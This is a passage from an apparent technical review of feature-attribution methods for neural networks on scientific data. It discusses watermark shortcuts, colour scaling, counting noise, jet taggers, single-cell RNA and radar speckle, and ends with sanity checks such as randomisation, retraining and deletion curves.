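Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether importance scores depend on what a network has learned or on what stands out in the image. They took 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs and added a pale, translucent watermark to some of them. One group of networks trained on data in which 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had the watermark, a second on data in which half of each animal's pictures had it, and a third on data without watermarks.

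The first group did learn the shortcut. These networks had an AUROC of 0.92 on data with the same imbalance, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. (AUROC is the probability that a network ranks a random dog above a random cat.)

The researchers then explained predictions for the same test pictures with and without the watermark. They divided the average absolute score per pixel in the watermarked area by the average over the whole picture, so a value of 1 means that the area is nothing special. For cat pictures, integrated gradients gave these values, shown with two comparisons that involve no network:

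| Source of the map | With watermark | Without watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained with watermarks mostly on dogs | 1.89 | 1.11 |
| Network trained with watermarks on half of each | 1.72 | 1.03 |
| Network trained without watermarks | 2.44 | 1.17 |
| Edge-detection filter | 1.79 | 1.07 |
| The picture itself | 1.40 | 0.97 |

The watermark scored highest in networks trained without watermarks. The other four methods (Deconvolution, Gradient SHAP and two versions of LRP) gave similar results. Across the five methods, the presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the scores. Whether the watermark had been useful or irrelevant in training explained only 2% to 3%.

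A highlighted watermark is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned a shortcut. Clark and colleagues also argue that the maps are largely independent of the model. This is less certain, because a feature can affect a network's output without having been useful in training. The AUROC of the networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 on evenly watermarked data, so some of the importance assigned to the watermark in their maps may reflect its actual effect. The absolute values also don't show whether the watermark pushed the prediction towards "dog", as the shortcut should.

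Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted pixel values, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks were about as accurate. But Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark, as did integrated gradients for two of the three groups. Deconvolution and the other version of LRP still gave the area more importance when it had a watermark.

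The zero baseline explains much of this reversal because it favors bright pixels in the normal encoding and dark pixels in the inverted one. This bias can be far larger in high-dynamic-range data than in these pictures, where all values lie between 0 and 1.

In a second experiment, the researchers changed the lightness of entire photographs of animals and vehicles. For every method except Deconvolution, brighter versions got higher scores for lightness and darker versions got lower ones, regardless of the training data. Neither experiment included class activation maps or networks with random weights like those used in the randomisation test.

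### How one pixel can blank out the map

Even accurate scores can be misleading once a plotting script has turned them into colours. The usual default is min–max scaling:

colour value = (a − a_min)/(a_max − a_min)

Attribution scores can themselves span many orders of magnitude. Consider a map of 256 × 256 pixels in which one star pixel scores 1,000, 400 galaxy pixels score 1 each and the sky pixels score about 0.01. The choice of scale determines whether the galaxy is visible:

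| Scale | Sky | Galaxy | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, minimum to maximum | 0 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Logarithmic, 0.01 to 1,000 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Linear, clipped at the 99.9th percentile | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rank among all pixels | 0 to 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 |

The galaxy disappears on the linear scale because a display with 256 colours cannot show a difference of 0.001. The logarithmic scale shows all three levels, but it would also show a difference between scores of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶, which may be only rounding error. Its lower limit should therefore be near the scores of pixels known to be irrelevant.

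Clipping at a percentile works well if the percentile suits the size of the source. At the 99.9th percentile, the galaxy and the star look the same. Together they cover only 0.6% of the image, so clipping at the 99th percentile sets the upper limit to the value of a sky pixel, and the map shows mostly noise. Ranking has a similar drawback because it uses 99% of the colour range to show differences between sky pixels.

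No colour scale shows how much a whole region contributes. In this example, the star contributes 1,000, the sky 651 and the galaxy 400. The sky contributes more than the galaxy even though each sky pixel scores a hundredth as much as a galaxy pixel. Printing such totals next to the map helps.

Min–max scaling and absolute values both distort signed scores. In the two-pixel example with blank sky as the baseline, A scored −1 and B scored +3. Min–max scaling turns these into 0 and 1, and a score of zero becomes 0.25, so an irrelevant pixel appears slightly important and A's negative score looks like no evidence. Absolute values would show 1 and 3 and lose the sign. A colour scale with a neutral colour at zero and equal limits on both sides avoids both problems. For a wide range of signed scores, arsinh(a/s) compresses the extremes and keeps the sign, with s set to the typical score of an irrelevant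 pixel.

Scaling each map separately also makes different images hard to compare. *Enhancing Lyα Emitter Identification in HETDEX with a Convolutional Neural Network* (Mukae, Mentuch Cooper and colleagues, 2026) applies Grad-CAM++ to a network that separates the light of distant galaxies from noise in small spectral images. Every map is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the strongest point in a map of pure noise gets the same colour as the strongest point in a map of a clear galaxy, even if its original score was much lower. The maps also varied by layer, stretching along the spectrum in the first convolutional layer and concentrating on the central emission line in the last. Mukae and colleagues treat the maps as a qualitative aid rather than a definitive explanation.

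### What readers accept

*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) studied how the display affects people's judgement. Its 90 participants saw Grad-CAM maps of photographs, displayed as heatmaps, contours or masks with a single cut-off. For each photograph, they saw nine versions with different display limits and selected those that captured a given object well.

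Of the nine versions, the participants accepted an average of 3.6 when the maps covered too much and 2.4 when they covered too little. For maps that covered too much, the averages were 4.2 with contours, 3.9 with heatmaps and 2.6 with masks. People apparently used the colours to discount the weaker regions. They also preferred maps with a simple pattern to those with many levels.

This preference may have helped the class activation maps in the radio-galaxy benchmark, since such readers tend to accept a broad, smooth patch over the source. But the participants judged whether a map matched an object rather than the network's reasoning.

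For heatmaps, the lower display limit affected the answers most. Raising it hides weak scores and can make an overly broad map look well focused. Zhao and colleagues worked with maps already scaled from 0 to 1, so their results do not show how well people read a logarithmic colour bar. Researchers can help readers by using the same limits for all images and showing the input beside each map, blurred to the map's resolution and drawn in the same colours. If the input and map look alike, the map may only be following the brightness.

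## What do noise and empty pixels do to explanations of counts?

The number of photons or particles a detector counts varies between measurements, even if the source stays the same. If they arrive independently, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so the scatter is the square root of the mean, as mentioned earlier. A brighter pixel therefore has more noise in counts but less as a percentage of its value. In the two-pixel example, pixel A (9 counts) is uncertain by about 3 counts, or 33%, while pixel B (99,999 counts) is uncertain by about 316 counts, or 0.3%.

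### SmoothGrad's noise level

In *SmoothGrad* (2017), Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues introduced averaging gradient maps over noisy copies of an image because a classifier's gradient can change sharply between two photographs that look identical. They add Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation to every pixel. They chose the usual noise level, 10% to 20% of the image's range, by judging the maps by eye, and found that using more than about 50 copies improved the maps little. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses noise levels of 5% to 20%.

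In the two-pixel example, 10% of the range is about 10,000 counts, which is 32 times the real scatter of pixel B and more than 3,000 times that of pixel A. Nearly half of the noisy copies give pixel A a negative count, for which log₁₀(1 + count) is usually undefined. The software then returns an error value, which can make the whole average invalid.

Setting negative counts to zero prevents the error but distorts the map. Pixel A is then empty in half of the copies, where its raw-unit gradient is 0.43, and has thousands of counts in most of the others, where its gradient is near zero. The average gradient is about 0.22, five times the correct 0.043. A pixel with 200 counts would get nearly the same score, so the map no longer distinguishes between faint pixels.

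This problem is milder in photographs. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, applied SmoothGrad with 20% noise to 1,000 photographs and found that 12.6% of the noisy pixel values fell outside the valid range. In an image of faint sky with one bright star, close to half would fall outside it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes keeping the noisy copies within the valid range, but doing this with counts causes the distortion described above.

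### Noise that suits counts

The simplest alternative is to add the noise in model units, after taking the logarithm. Both pixels then vary by the same factor instead of the same number of counts. The table compares this with two methods based on counting noise and shows the range within one standard deviation.

| Method | Pixel A (9 counts) | Pixel B (99,999 counts) |
|---|---|---|
| Real counting noise | 6 to 12 | 99,683 to 100,315 |
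| 10% of the range, raw units | −10,000 to 10,000 | 90,000 to 110,000 |
| 10% of the range, model units | 3 to 24 | 40,000 to 250,000 |
| Poisson resampling | 6 to 12 | 99,683 to 100,315 |
| Noise of 1 after a square-root transform | 6 to 12 | 99,683 to 100,315 |

Adding noise in model units works much better for faint pixels, but the noise is too strong for bright ones. Real counting noise changes u by about 0.13 for pixel A and 0.0014 for pixel B, so no single noise level matches both. The added noise can still make empty pixels negative.

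Poisson resampling replaces each count x with a random draw from a Poisson distribution with mean x, so every result is a non-negative whole number. However, the recorded image already contains counting noise, so resampling roughly doubles the variance. An empty pixel stays empty in every resampled image, although its expected count may be above zero. Drawing from a smoothed estimate of the image solves both problems, provided the smoothing does not erase small sources.

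Another option is to keep each recorded count with a probability of, say, 90%. For Poisson data, the result has exactly the same statistics as an exposure 90% as long. This works best for networks trained on exposures of different lengths.

The last row of the table uses a variance-stabilising transform, which makes the noise equally large in every pixel. The scatter of a transformed count y(x) is approximately the slope of the transform times √x, the scatter of x. Setting this product to 1 gives a slope of 1/√x, so y = 2√x. The Anscombe transform, y = 2√(x + 3/8), is more accurate for small counts. It turns pixels A and B into 6.1 and 632.5, each with a scatter of about 1, though below a few counts the scatter is no longer close to 1. The user adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, converts the result back to counts and applies the network's usual input transform.

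These methods need actual counts. Subtracting the background or dividing by the exposure time makes the variance differ from the mean, so the user has to undo such steps first. Electronic noise in the detector needs its own term.

Although SmoothGrad was not meant to imitate a detector, realistic noise gives its average a clear meaning, namely the typical gradient over images that the detector could equally well have recorded. SmoothGrad blurs the gradient over neighbouring inputs, as Zhou and colleagues show, and realistic noise may be too weak to smooth the gradient for a bright pixel. A user who needs more smoothing can double the noise and check which features of the map remain.

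Zhou and colleagues propose setting each pixel's noise by its distance from the nearest end of the valid range. With their recommended setting and a range from 0 to 99,999, pixel A gets noise of 4 counts, close to its real noise of 3. This is a coincidence, since a pixel with 50,000 counts gets noise of about 22,000, while its real noise is 224. Pixels at either end of the range, including all empty ones, get no noise.

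Smilkov and colleagues also found that networks trained with added noise gave cleaner maps, even without SmoothGrad. In *SINAPSE*, Carreau, Matta and colleagues (2026) trained a network to distinguish neutrons from gamma rays by the shape of detector pulses, adding noise set relative to the strength of each pulse. If an explanation method adds similar noise, the network's inputs resemble its training data.

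### When emptiness is evidence

In many scientific datasets, most entries are zero. A single empty entry is usually weak evidence, because an entry with an expected count of 1 is empty 37% of the time and one with an expected count of 3 is empty 5% of the time. But many empty entries together, or one where counts are usually high, can determine a classification.

As with the cosmic voids, a baseline of zero gives these entries no score. Occlusion with zeros also misses them, because it replaces one zero with another.

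Suppose a network identifies a type of cell by the presence of gene 1 and the absence of gene 2, with f = u₁ − u₂. A cell has 9 counts of gene 1 and none of gene 2, so the output is 1. Compared with an empty cell, gene 1 scores +1 and gene 2 scores 0. Compared with a typical cell that has 9 counts of gene 1 and 99 of gene 2, gene 1 scores 0 and gene 2 scores +2, because the two cells differ only in gene 2. In raw units, the gradient for gene 2 is ten times as large as the gradient for gene 1 and has the opposite sign, so a gradient map differs from both sets of scores.

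*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) avoids the problem by using an average as the baseline. Its inputs are features extracted from inside another neural network, and about 87% of their values are zero.

Networks often need inputs of a fixed length, so researchers pad the unused places with zeros that nobody measured. In one widely used collection of simulated particle collisions, each event has room for 200 particles, and most events need padding. A padded place gets no score from a zero baseline, although the number of particles may be informative. Standardising the data turns the padding into a non-zero value that can receive a score. An average baseline compares the empty place with an average particle.

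It is safer to mask the padding so that it doesn't affect the network's output, and to compute the explanation by adding or removing whole particles. The number of particles can be a separate input with its own attribution score.

### Jet taggers: three measures, two rankings

The padded collection comes from research on jets, the narrow sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. A jet tagger is a network that estimates which kind of particle started the jet. Top quarks are a common target because they usually decay into three smaller sprays.

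Agarwal, Hay and colleagues (2020) applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to several taggers in *Explainable AI for ML jet taggers using expert variables*. Their simplest images had 16 × 16 pixels and contained 20 particles, so at least 236 of the 256 pixels were empty and could not receive relevance. They also gave the networks quantities that physicists already use, such as the angle between two sprays. This angle can receive relevance even when all the pixels between the sprays are empty.

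*A Detailed Study of Interpretability of Deep Neural Network based Top Taggers* (Khot, Neubauer and Roy, 2023) compared LRP, SHAP and ΔAUC on taggers trained and tested on two million simulated jets. ΔAUC is the drop in a tagger's AUC (called AUROC in the watermark experiment) when one input is replaced with its average over all jets, or with zero where that makes more sense. SHAP also used average values as its starting point.

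The simplest tagger received the momentum and two angles of each of the 30 most energetic particles. ΔAUC and SHAP ranked several angles highest, while LRP gave high rankings to momenta, including some that barely differed between top jets and background jets.

Khot and colleagues trace the disagreement to LRP's reference point. An input that is large in every jet can receive a large relevance without helping to tell jets apart. For example, a network might add a momentum that is always between 4.9 and 5.1 to an angle that varies between −1 and 1. LRP gives the momentum a relevance of about 5 and the angle at most 1, even though the angle causes nearly all of the differences between outputs.

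Their remedy is differential relevance, the change in output when an input's average replaces its actual value:

δrₖ = f(x) − f(x with xₖ replaced by x̄ₖ) ≈ (xₖ − x̄ₖ) × ∂f/∂xₖ

Averaging the absolute values over many jets again ranked many of the angles near the top. Differential relevance, SHAP and ΔAUC all compare an input with its average, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. Retraining the tagger without the momentum of the most energetic particle, a more independent test, lowered its AUC only from 0.971 to 0.970. A network can therefore perform almost as well without that momentum, but the original network may still have used it.

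Input transforms also affected the ranking. The simplest tagger's preprocessing rotated every jet so that both angles of its most energetic particle were zero, which meant these angles could never appear important. In another tagger without this rotation, one of them ranked first for top jets. Differential relevance also favours inputs with long tails, since it grows with an input's distance from its average.

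### Correlated inputs

A second tagger in the study used the jet's mass, its momentum and a set of subjettiness variables, which describe how well a given number of smaller sprays accounts for the jet. Many of these variables were strongly correlated, some almost perfectly. ΔAUC ranked two of the near-duplicates above the jet's mass, while SHAP ranked the mass higher.

Changing one of two nearly duplicate inputs creates a combination that no real jet has. The network's output may then change sharply, even if the changed input adds no information of its own. Khot and colleagues therefore distinguish between an input that the trained network depends on and one that contributes independent information.

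To test this, they retrained the tagger with only one family of subjettiness variables, plus mass and momentum, and called the performance almost identical. The AUC fell only from 0.980 to 0.976, but when the taggers accepted 30% of top jets, the original let through one in 796 background jets and the smaller one let through one in 516, or 54% more. Physicists looking for rare particles would notice the difference, so the omitted variables were not entirely redundant.

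Another of their remedies was to examine how active the network's hidden units were. In the simplest tagger, about 70% of them were less than a fifth as active as the most active unit in their layer. A version with 16,000 adjustable weights instead of 59,000 performed just as well.

### Inside a jet tagger

Attribution shows which inputs matter but not how the network combines them. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a small Particle Transformer trained on jets from the same collection. The model has 16 attention heads, which combine information from different particles.

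They first switched off each head in turn by setting its output to zero. The six most important heads alone gave an AUC of 0.953, compared with 0.979 for the full network. They describe this as keeping 97.3% of the performance, but guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the six heads keep about 94% of the full network's improvement over guessing. Of 200 random sets of six heads, eight did at least as well, so the chosen set is unusually good but not unique.

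They traced how information flows by copying one head's output from a run on a normal jet into a run on an altered jet. They interpret the results as a chain in which one early head provides most of the signal, three others pass it on, and a late head reads it out.

Rai and Ganguly also tested which physical quantities a simple linear model could recover from the network's internal values. Measures of two-pronged structure were easier to recover than measures of three-pronged structure. They suggest that the network mainly detects the W boson, a particle from the top quark's decay that itself splits in two. This is plausible, but information inside a network does not necessarily affect its output.

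When the researchers added Gaussian noise to the jets, at levels from 0.05 to 2 times the natural spread of the data, the network classified them as background with high confidence at every level. The training jets covered only a narrow range of momenta, so even weak noise apparently produced off-distribution inputs. Swapping in particles from real jets avoided the problem. The failure with noise was a side result, but it matters for every method that adds noise. SmoothGrad was not part of the study, but its averages could easily describe how the network behaves on similar off-distribution inputs.

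### Sequencing counts

Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA molecules from each gene in individual cells. Most counts are zero, either because the gene is inactive or because sequencing missed its few molecules. According to *Doloris* (2025), many of these zeros carry biological information.

A common input transform scales every cell to the same total and then takes a logarithm, for example

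uᵢ = ln(1 + 10,000 × xᵢ/N)

where xᵢ is the count for gene i and N is the cell's total. In a cell with 5,000 counts, a single molecule of a gene raises u from 0 to 1.10. With 20,000 counts, it raises u only to 0.41. An explanation may therefore partly reflect how thoroughly the laboratory sequenced each cell. An extra molecule of one gene also increases N and slightly lowers the values of all other active genes, so converting gradients to raw counts requires more than a separate factor for each gene. Randomly removing counts, as described above for images, would show whether an explanation survives shallower sequencing. The same test suits genomic coverage, the number of sequenced fragments that overlap each position in a genome.

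Researchers use very different baselines for such data. *Consensus label propagation with graph convolutional networks* applies DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a reference input. The paper sets the reference to zero for every gene. *scHFBiMamba* (2026) applies expected gradients with 1,000 real cells as baselines. *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-cell RNA-seq Foundation Models* (2025) warns that attributions are highly sensitive to the comparison cell. To explain why a cell activates a learned concept, it replaces one gene's value at a time with the value from the most similar cells that do not activate the concept, so a missing gene can receive a score.

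Removing an inactive gene changes nothing, so a random set of genes, most of them inactive, is too easy to beat in a removal test. *Panoramic modelling of single-cell transcriptomes at scale with CellNet* (2026) matches its random sets to the tested genes in number of active genes and total expression.

The most direct evidence comes from Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*. They applied LRP to classifiers built on two families of large pretrained models, using about 61,000 blood cells and 61,000 brain cells. For each cell, they checked whether known marker genes ranked near the top. Ranking genes by relevance found the markers much better than ranking by expression, so the explanations did more than follow the largest counts. For 22 subtypes of blood cells, the relevance rankings also matched the markers better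 when the prediction was correct.

Relevance was still concentrated among the most active genes. One family of models receives only the 200 or 1,000 most active genes, listed from most to least active. A gene's position in the list therefore cannot be separated from its expression, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues do not conclude that the models merely favour early positions. Genes missing from the list cannot receive a score, so these explanations cannot directly show that a gene's absence mattered.

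Correlated inputs are a problem here too, because some genes regulate others. In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to recognise blood cells exposed to interferon-β, an immune signal. DeepSHAP and integrated gradients with a zero baseline ranked the regulators at the top of an estimated gene network below the genes they control. The paper's version of integrated gradients, which passes credit back along known regulatory links, ranked the regulators higher, both on these cells and on simulated ones. But the standard methods may have described the neural network correctly, since a classifier can rely on the controlled genes alone. Michiels and colleagues say their method is for finding biological causes, not for debugging a model.

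Few studies seem to change only the logarithm or only the treatment of zeros. The evidence that the choice of baseline matters is so far clearer than the evidence on how much error each preprocessing step causes.

### Speckle in radar images

Radar images have a different kind of noise. Echoes from many small reflectors within one pixel can reinforce or cancel each other, which produces a grainy pattern called speckle. Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, model the measured intensity I as the true reflectivity R multiplied by a random factor S:

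I = R × S

S has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1/L, where L is the number of independent measurements, or "looks", averaged. With one look, the scatter is as large as the signal in both bright and dark areas. Brighter pixels therefore have the same relative error as dark ones, unlike in photon counts, where relative error falls as the count rises.

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, log I = log R + log S, so the noise becomes equally strong everywhere. For a single look, its standard deviation is about 5.6 decibels (10 decibels are a factor of ten). The model that Singh and Krishna studied receives values from −40 to 10 decibels, so SmoothGrad's usual noise setting of 10% of the input range would be 5 decibels, close to the single-look level. The added noise would still differ from real speckle, which has a long tail towards dark values in decibels and is often correlated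 between neighbouring pixels.

Researchers studied which neurons matter when speckle degrades the output of SARMAE, a network trained to reconstruct hidden parts of radar images. They added speckle to artificial scenes and measured how much worse the reconstructions became. They then replaced the activations of selected neurons with those from the clean scene and calculated what share of the lost quality this restored.

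Thirty-eight neurons responded selectively to speckle, mostly to its skewed distribution of values. When parts of the image were hidden, 36 remained selective, but restoring these 36 made the reconstruction slightly worse, with a recovery of −2.5%. Restoring a different set of 64 neurons in an early layer recovered 44.1%, and 96.5% of this improvement remained when the selective neurons were held at their noisy values.

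To choose the 64 neurons, the researchers multiplied the difference between each neuron's clean and noisy activation by the gradient of the reconstruction quality, a score much like input×gradient. In a separate test, neurons chosen this way recovered 44.7%, compared with 29.1% for the 64 neurons whose activations changed most and at most 5.1% for random sets. Equally large changes taken from another scene made the result worse. The size of a neuron's response to noise is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the output, much as a pixel's brightness is.

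The practical benefit is limited. Clean activations are not available for a real image, and a linear regression that estimated them from the noisy ones recovered only 20.6%, while averaging neighbouring pixels before running the model recovered 47.6%. Restoring the 64 neurons also brought no clear benefit in land-cover classification. The tests on satellite images used added speckle because the speckle already in the researchers' Sentinel-1 images did too little damage to test a repair.

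## Which checks work when the right explanation is unknown?

For most real data, nobody knows which pixels a network relied on, so researchers cannot directly check whether an attribution map is correct. They can still test whether it has properties that any correct explanation needs. It makes sense to run checks that take seconds before those that require training new networks.

### Comparing two maps

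Most of these checks compare two attribution maps, usually by their linear (Pearson) correlation, which works poorly when scores span a wide range. Suppose two maps of 256 × 256 pixels both give the same one-pixel star a score of 1,000, and the other scores are unrelated random numbers with a standard deviation of 1. The linear correlation is 0.94, although the maps agree on only that pixel.

A rank (Spearman) correlation compares the order of the scores instead of their size, and it would be about zero here. But it can miss agreement that is limited to a few pixels. If two maps agree perfectly on 400 galaxy pixels at the top of the ranking and differ randomly in the sky, the rank correlation is only about 0.02. It is best to report both correlations, calculated separately for each intensity band, such as each factor of ten in counts. The overlap between the two maps' highest-scoring pixels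 is also useful.

*qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested an image classifier with built-in explanation maps by replacing the network's weights with random ones. The old and new maps still had a cosine similarity of 0.963, but their rank correlation was negative, and their top 10% of patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is often high for maps without negative scores. If the scores vary by only 20% around their mean, two unrelated maps have a cosine similarity of 0.96.

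### Completeness error

For methods that satisfy completeness, the first check is to add up the scores and compare the sum with f(x) − f(x′), the change in output from baseline to input. A large gap usually comes from a programming error or too few integration steps, as in the earlier example with raw counts.

Researchers often divide the gap by the change in output, but this fails if the change is close to zero. With a baseline of 999 counts, the two-pixel example has scores of −2 and +2, which add up to 0, so even a tiny gap gives an infinite relative error. Dividing by the sum of the absolute scores, which is 4 here, avoids the problem.

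A small overall error can still be serious for faint sources. In the earlier map, where a star contributed 1,000, the sky 651 and a galaxy 400, an error of 5% of the total is 103, about a quarter of the galaxy's contribution. Doubling the number of steps and comparing the sums in each intensity band shows which bands contain the error.

A completeness check tests whether a map's pixel values add up to the required total. Sarpong and Commey call it trivial for methods that satisfy completeness by design. It can catch errors in the calculation, but it can't show that the explanation is right, because a map that gave every pixel an equal share of the total would also pass.

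### Re-encoding the data

The constant-shift experiment by Kindermans and colleagues showed that two networks with identical outputs can get different maps if their data have different zeros. Researchers can run the same test on their own network. Suppose the network receives u, and they want to switch to standardised values v = (u − m)/s. For each first-layer neuron, they change the weights and bias to

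w′ = s·w and b′ = b + m Σᵢ wᵢ

so that w′·v + b′ = w·u + b, exactly as before. The outputs of the two networks should agree to within rounding error before anyone compares the maps. Convolutional layers need extra care because they usually pad the edges of the image with zeros, and zero represents a different value after the shift. Padding with −m/s instead keeps the outputs the same.

If the maps differ, the researcher most likely forgot to convert the baseline. Maps from integrated gradients may also differ after a nonlinear change of units, but this difference is not an error, because the change of units alters the integration path.

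Correlations between old and new scores can be perfect even when an explanation has failed. Suppose every pixel has a gradient of 1 and the new encoding adds 0.5 to every value. All input×gradient scores then rise by 0.5, so the linear and rank correlations are both exactly 1. But the score of a blank sky pixel might rise from 0.1 to 0.6, while that of a star rises only from 7.6 to 8.1. Comparing the typical score in each intensity band before and after the encoding change reveals the difference.

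*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, notes that this test suits any type of explanation for which a similarity measure exists. But a map can pass without depending on the network, so the next check changes the network.

### Randomising weights and labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two randomisation tests. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random values, working back from the last layer to the first, and computes a new map at each stage. The second trains a new network on images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a map barely changes in these tests, it cannot show what the original network learned.

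Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the weight-randomisation test. Guided Backprop and its combination with Grad-CAM barely reacted to random weights. The result for input×gradient and integrated gradients depended on how the researchers measured similarity. The outline of a bird remained visible after they randomised many layers, and the rank correlation between absolute scores stayed high. But the signs became random, and the rank correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost immediately. Sarpong and Commey list both methods as passing, which is true only for signed scores.

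The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input, and this effect grows with the dynamic range. Multiplying the same image by two unrelated sets of random gradients gives two maps. The correlation between the logarithms of their absolute scores is about 0.45 if the pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and about 0.81 if they are raw counts whose base-10 logarithms are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A map of absolute scores can therefore look convincing even when the gradients are noise. Also comparing each map with the input image makes this easier to notice.

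Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue against using the randomisation test to rank methods. They prove that a map of random noise gets close to the best possible score because it doesn't resemble any other map, so a noisy method can beat a better one. On photographs, Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP did poorly in the test. But they clearly outperformed plain gradients, input×gradient and integrated gradients when the researchers covered the highest-scoring regions with blurred patches and measured the effect on the output.

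They also show that large activations tend to dominate the output even when the later layers have random weights. This matters for wide-range data, as the two-pixel example shows. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives pixels A and B, and B's contribution is positive. The chance that A contributes more than B is about 1 in 16 in model units (values 1 and 5), but only 1 in 35,000 in raw counts. A faithful map of a random network should therefore highlight B, the brighter pixel. If the trained network also relies on B, the two maps will look alike even when both are faithful. Comparing the maps within intensity bands reduces this problem.

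The result of a sanity check also depends on the images. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) created tasks with several objects in each image, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backprop passed this version of the test. If an image contains just one object, the maps of trained and random networks may both highlight it because there is little else in the image. Telescope images centred on a single galaxy have the same weakness, and adding a second, irrelevant galaxy could fix it.

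Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map, but not which of two passing methods is better. Recent work mostly uses it in this limited way. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the criticism and uses the test as a complementary diagnostic. When the researchers randomised the last three layers of a photograph classifier, the new maps from one method, SplitLRP, had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. The earlier layers kept their trained weights, so this result alone does not prove that SplitLRP ignores the network.

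*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which standard brain-scan analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper proposes a more useful role for random networks as a null hypothesis, the result to expect if the network has learned nothing relevant. For example, an astronomer could measure what share of the attribution falls on a galaxy in the trained network and in 19 random ones. If the trained network were no different from the random ones, it would have the largest share only 1 time in 20.

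Comparing a map with one from a network with random weights is especially helpful when the map shows no clear pattern. In *GNN-VIEW*, Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) explain a network's poor rainfall forecast during Hurricane Laura. The attribution was spread fairly evenly over many input fields, and the rainfall six hours earlier was not among the top ten. They suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that the network may fall back on large-scale weather patterns. An untrained network might also spread its attribution evenly, so the comparison helps to judge such a result.

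### Retraining with new seeds

Training starts from random weights and presents the data in random order, so two training runs produce different networks even with identical data and settings. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, studied how much this affects attribution maps. They trained 30 copies of each network and calculated the signal-to-noise ratio

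SNR = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖

where μ is the average map, σ is the standard deviation of each pixel's score across the copies, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. A value below 1 means that the differences between copies are larger than what they have in common. On photographs of ten kinds of object, three types of network gave these ranges:

| Method | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.33–0.42 |
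| Plain gradient | 0.44–0.59 |
| SmoothGrad (applied to integrated gradients) | 0.47–0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.58–0.73 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.59–0.98 |
| LIME | 0.92–1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, last layers | 1.37–3.17 |

Only Grad-CAM had a ratio above 1, and on a second set of photographs its ratio fell to 0.82 for one network. The 30 copies of one of these networks all had accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%, so a few badly trained copies did not cause the differences between maps. When every copy started from the same weights, the ratio for plain gradients rose only from 0.69 to 0.83, so the random order of the training data also matters.

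An unstable map can still describe one network faithfully, but the instability is a problem for researchers who want to learn about galaxies or tumours from the map. Woerl and colleagues address this by averaging the maps of many networks. The signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the number of networks, so averaging 30 improves it about 5.5 times, which raises it above 1 for every method in the table. Averaging makes less sense for explaining why one particular network made a mistake.

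Stability does not prove faithfulness either, and Grad-CAM may owe part of its lead to its coarse, smooth maps.

When scores span a wide range, a few bright pixels can determine the ratio. Suppose a star scores 1,000 ± 100 across the copies, and 400 galaxy pixels score 1 ± 3 each. The overall ratio is 8.6, but the ratio for the galaxy alone is 0.33. Calculating the ratio separately for each intensity band shows that the galaxy's scores are unstable, which the overall ratio obscures.

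### Changing the baseline, fill and noise

The next check is to repeat the explanation with other reasonable settings, chosen before looking at any maps. A researcher might use two baselines, several patches of blank sky as fills, and SmoothGrad noise at half and twice the real counting noise.

Sarpong and Commey consider a conclusion that changes with the baseline a failure only if the researchers present the result as the only correct one or do not state their baseline. A conclusion that holds under every setting may still be wrong if all the altered images are unlike the model's training data.

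The size of the variation should suit the data. Suppose a network adds log₁₀(1 + count) over all pixels, and the baseline is a sky background of 99 counts. Raising the baseline by 10 counts, about the noise in one pixel, lowers every pixel's score by 0.04. The score of pixel B, with 99,999 counts, falls only from 3.00 to 2.96, but the total score of 65,000 pixels of blank sky falls by about 2,700. In this example, conclusions about individual bright pixels hold, while the total contribution of the sky depends almost entirely on the exact background level.

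### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion tests whether the highest-scoring pixels really affect the output. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, define it as

Del = (1/L) Σₖ f(x without its k highest-scoring pixels)

where k runs from 1 to L. A low value means that the output falls quickly. Insertion starts with a blank image, adds the highest-scoring pixels first, and looks for a fast rise.

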